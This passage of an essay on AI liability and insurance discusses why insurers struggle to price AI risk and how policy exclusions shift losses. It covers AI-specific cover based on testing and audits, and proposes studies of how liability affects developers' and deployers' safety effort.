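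Insurers normally set prices from past claims, but they have few for AI. The range of possible claims is also wide. Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026) notes that a database at MIT lists more than 1,700 AI risks. Insurers worry most that many losses could happen at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the *Financial Times* in 2025 that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous losses from one AI provider's mistake.

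An insurance exclusion changes the user's incentives and the compensation a victim can collect. Suppose a clinic with $100,000 in assets has a $1 million policy, and its chatbot causes a $500,000 injury. If the policy covers the injury, the patient collects the full amount and the clinic loses little beyond a higher premium. If the policy excludes it, the clinic loses all its assets and the patient collects $100,000. The exclusion gives the clinic more reason to supervise the chatbot, but the patient would have to seek the other $400,000 from the developer. Exclusions in deployers' policies therefore make residual liability more important.

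Some insurers sell cover specifically for AI and ask for evidence about the system before offering it. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian firm working with insurers at Lloyd's of London, tests a model before offering cover that can pay out if performance later drops. For example, if a customer service bot answered 95% of questions correctly in the test but only 85% afterwards, the policy could pay for the resulting losses. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup, has written a standard for AI agents that combines an audit with adversarial tests, and it uses the results to decide on cover.

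These requirements partly solve the problem of hidden effort, because an insurer can demand a test that a customer couldn't arrange. They work best for frequent errors. A test of a few thousand questions can measure a 5% error rate but would probably miss a failure that happens once in a million conversations, even a fatal one. A policy that pays only when performance declines also doesn't cover a model that was always bad at recognising a crisis.

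The largest developers have little insurance compared with their possible losses. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the amount much lower. Anthropic's copyright settlement was $1.5 billion, five times the higher figure. OpenAI and Anthropic can use investors' money to pay such sums, but a smaller developer can't. If insurers refuse to cover a smaller developer, it must choose, as in Shavell's model, between taking too little care and leaving the market.

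### A study that could settle it

Researchers could apply Galasso and Luo's method to AI when a court makes an unexpected ruling, and the San Francisco judge's decision on whether ChatGPT is a product would be a good opportunity. They would need several years of data from many developers on the staff and computing power devoted to safety, with separate figures for consumer chatbots, which the ruling affects, and coding tools for businesses, which it mostly doesn't. If safety spending on chatbots rose relative to coding tools after the ruling, liability would be a plausible cause. They would leave out OpenAI, since bad publicity from its own cases could have the same effect. A second comparison, with developers that have few American users, would help check whether a new safety technique had made such work cheaper for chatbots.

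Companies keep their safety budgets private, and a developer could relabel ordinary engineering as safety work. Researchers should therefore also run the same hidden set of test conversations every month and count the dangerous answers. If a new chatbot law came in the same month as the ruling, they couldn't separate the effects of the two.

An insurer could run a cleaner experiment on deployers by randomly assigning them AI policies that differ only in premium and deductible (the part of each loss that the customer pays). One group would have a $10,000 deductible, and the other would have a $100,000 deductible and a lower premium to compensate. If 40% of the first group tested their chatbots every month, the insurer would need about 390 firms in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase to 50% in the second group. The experiment would show how deployers respond when they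 bear more of the loss, but not how developers do.
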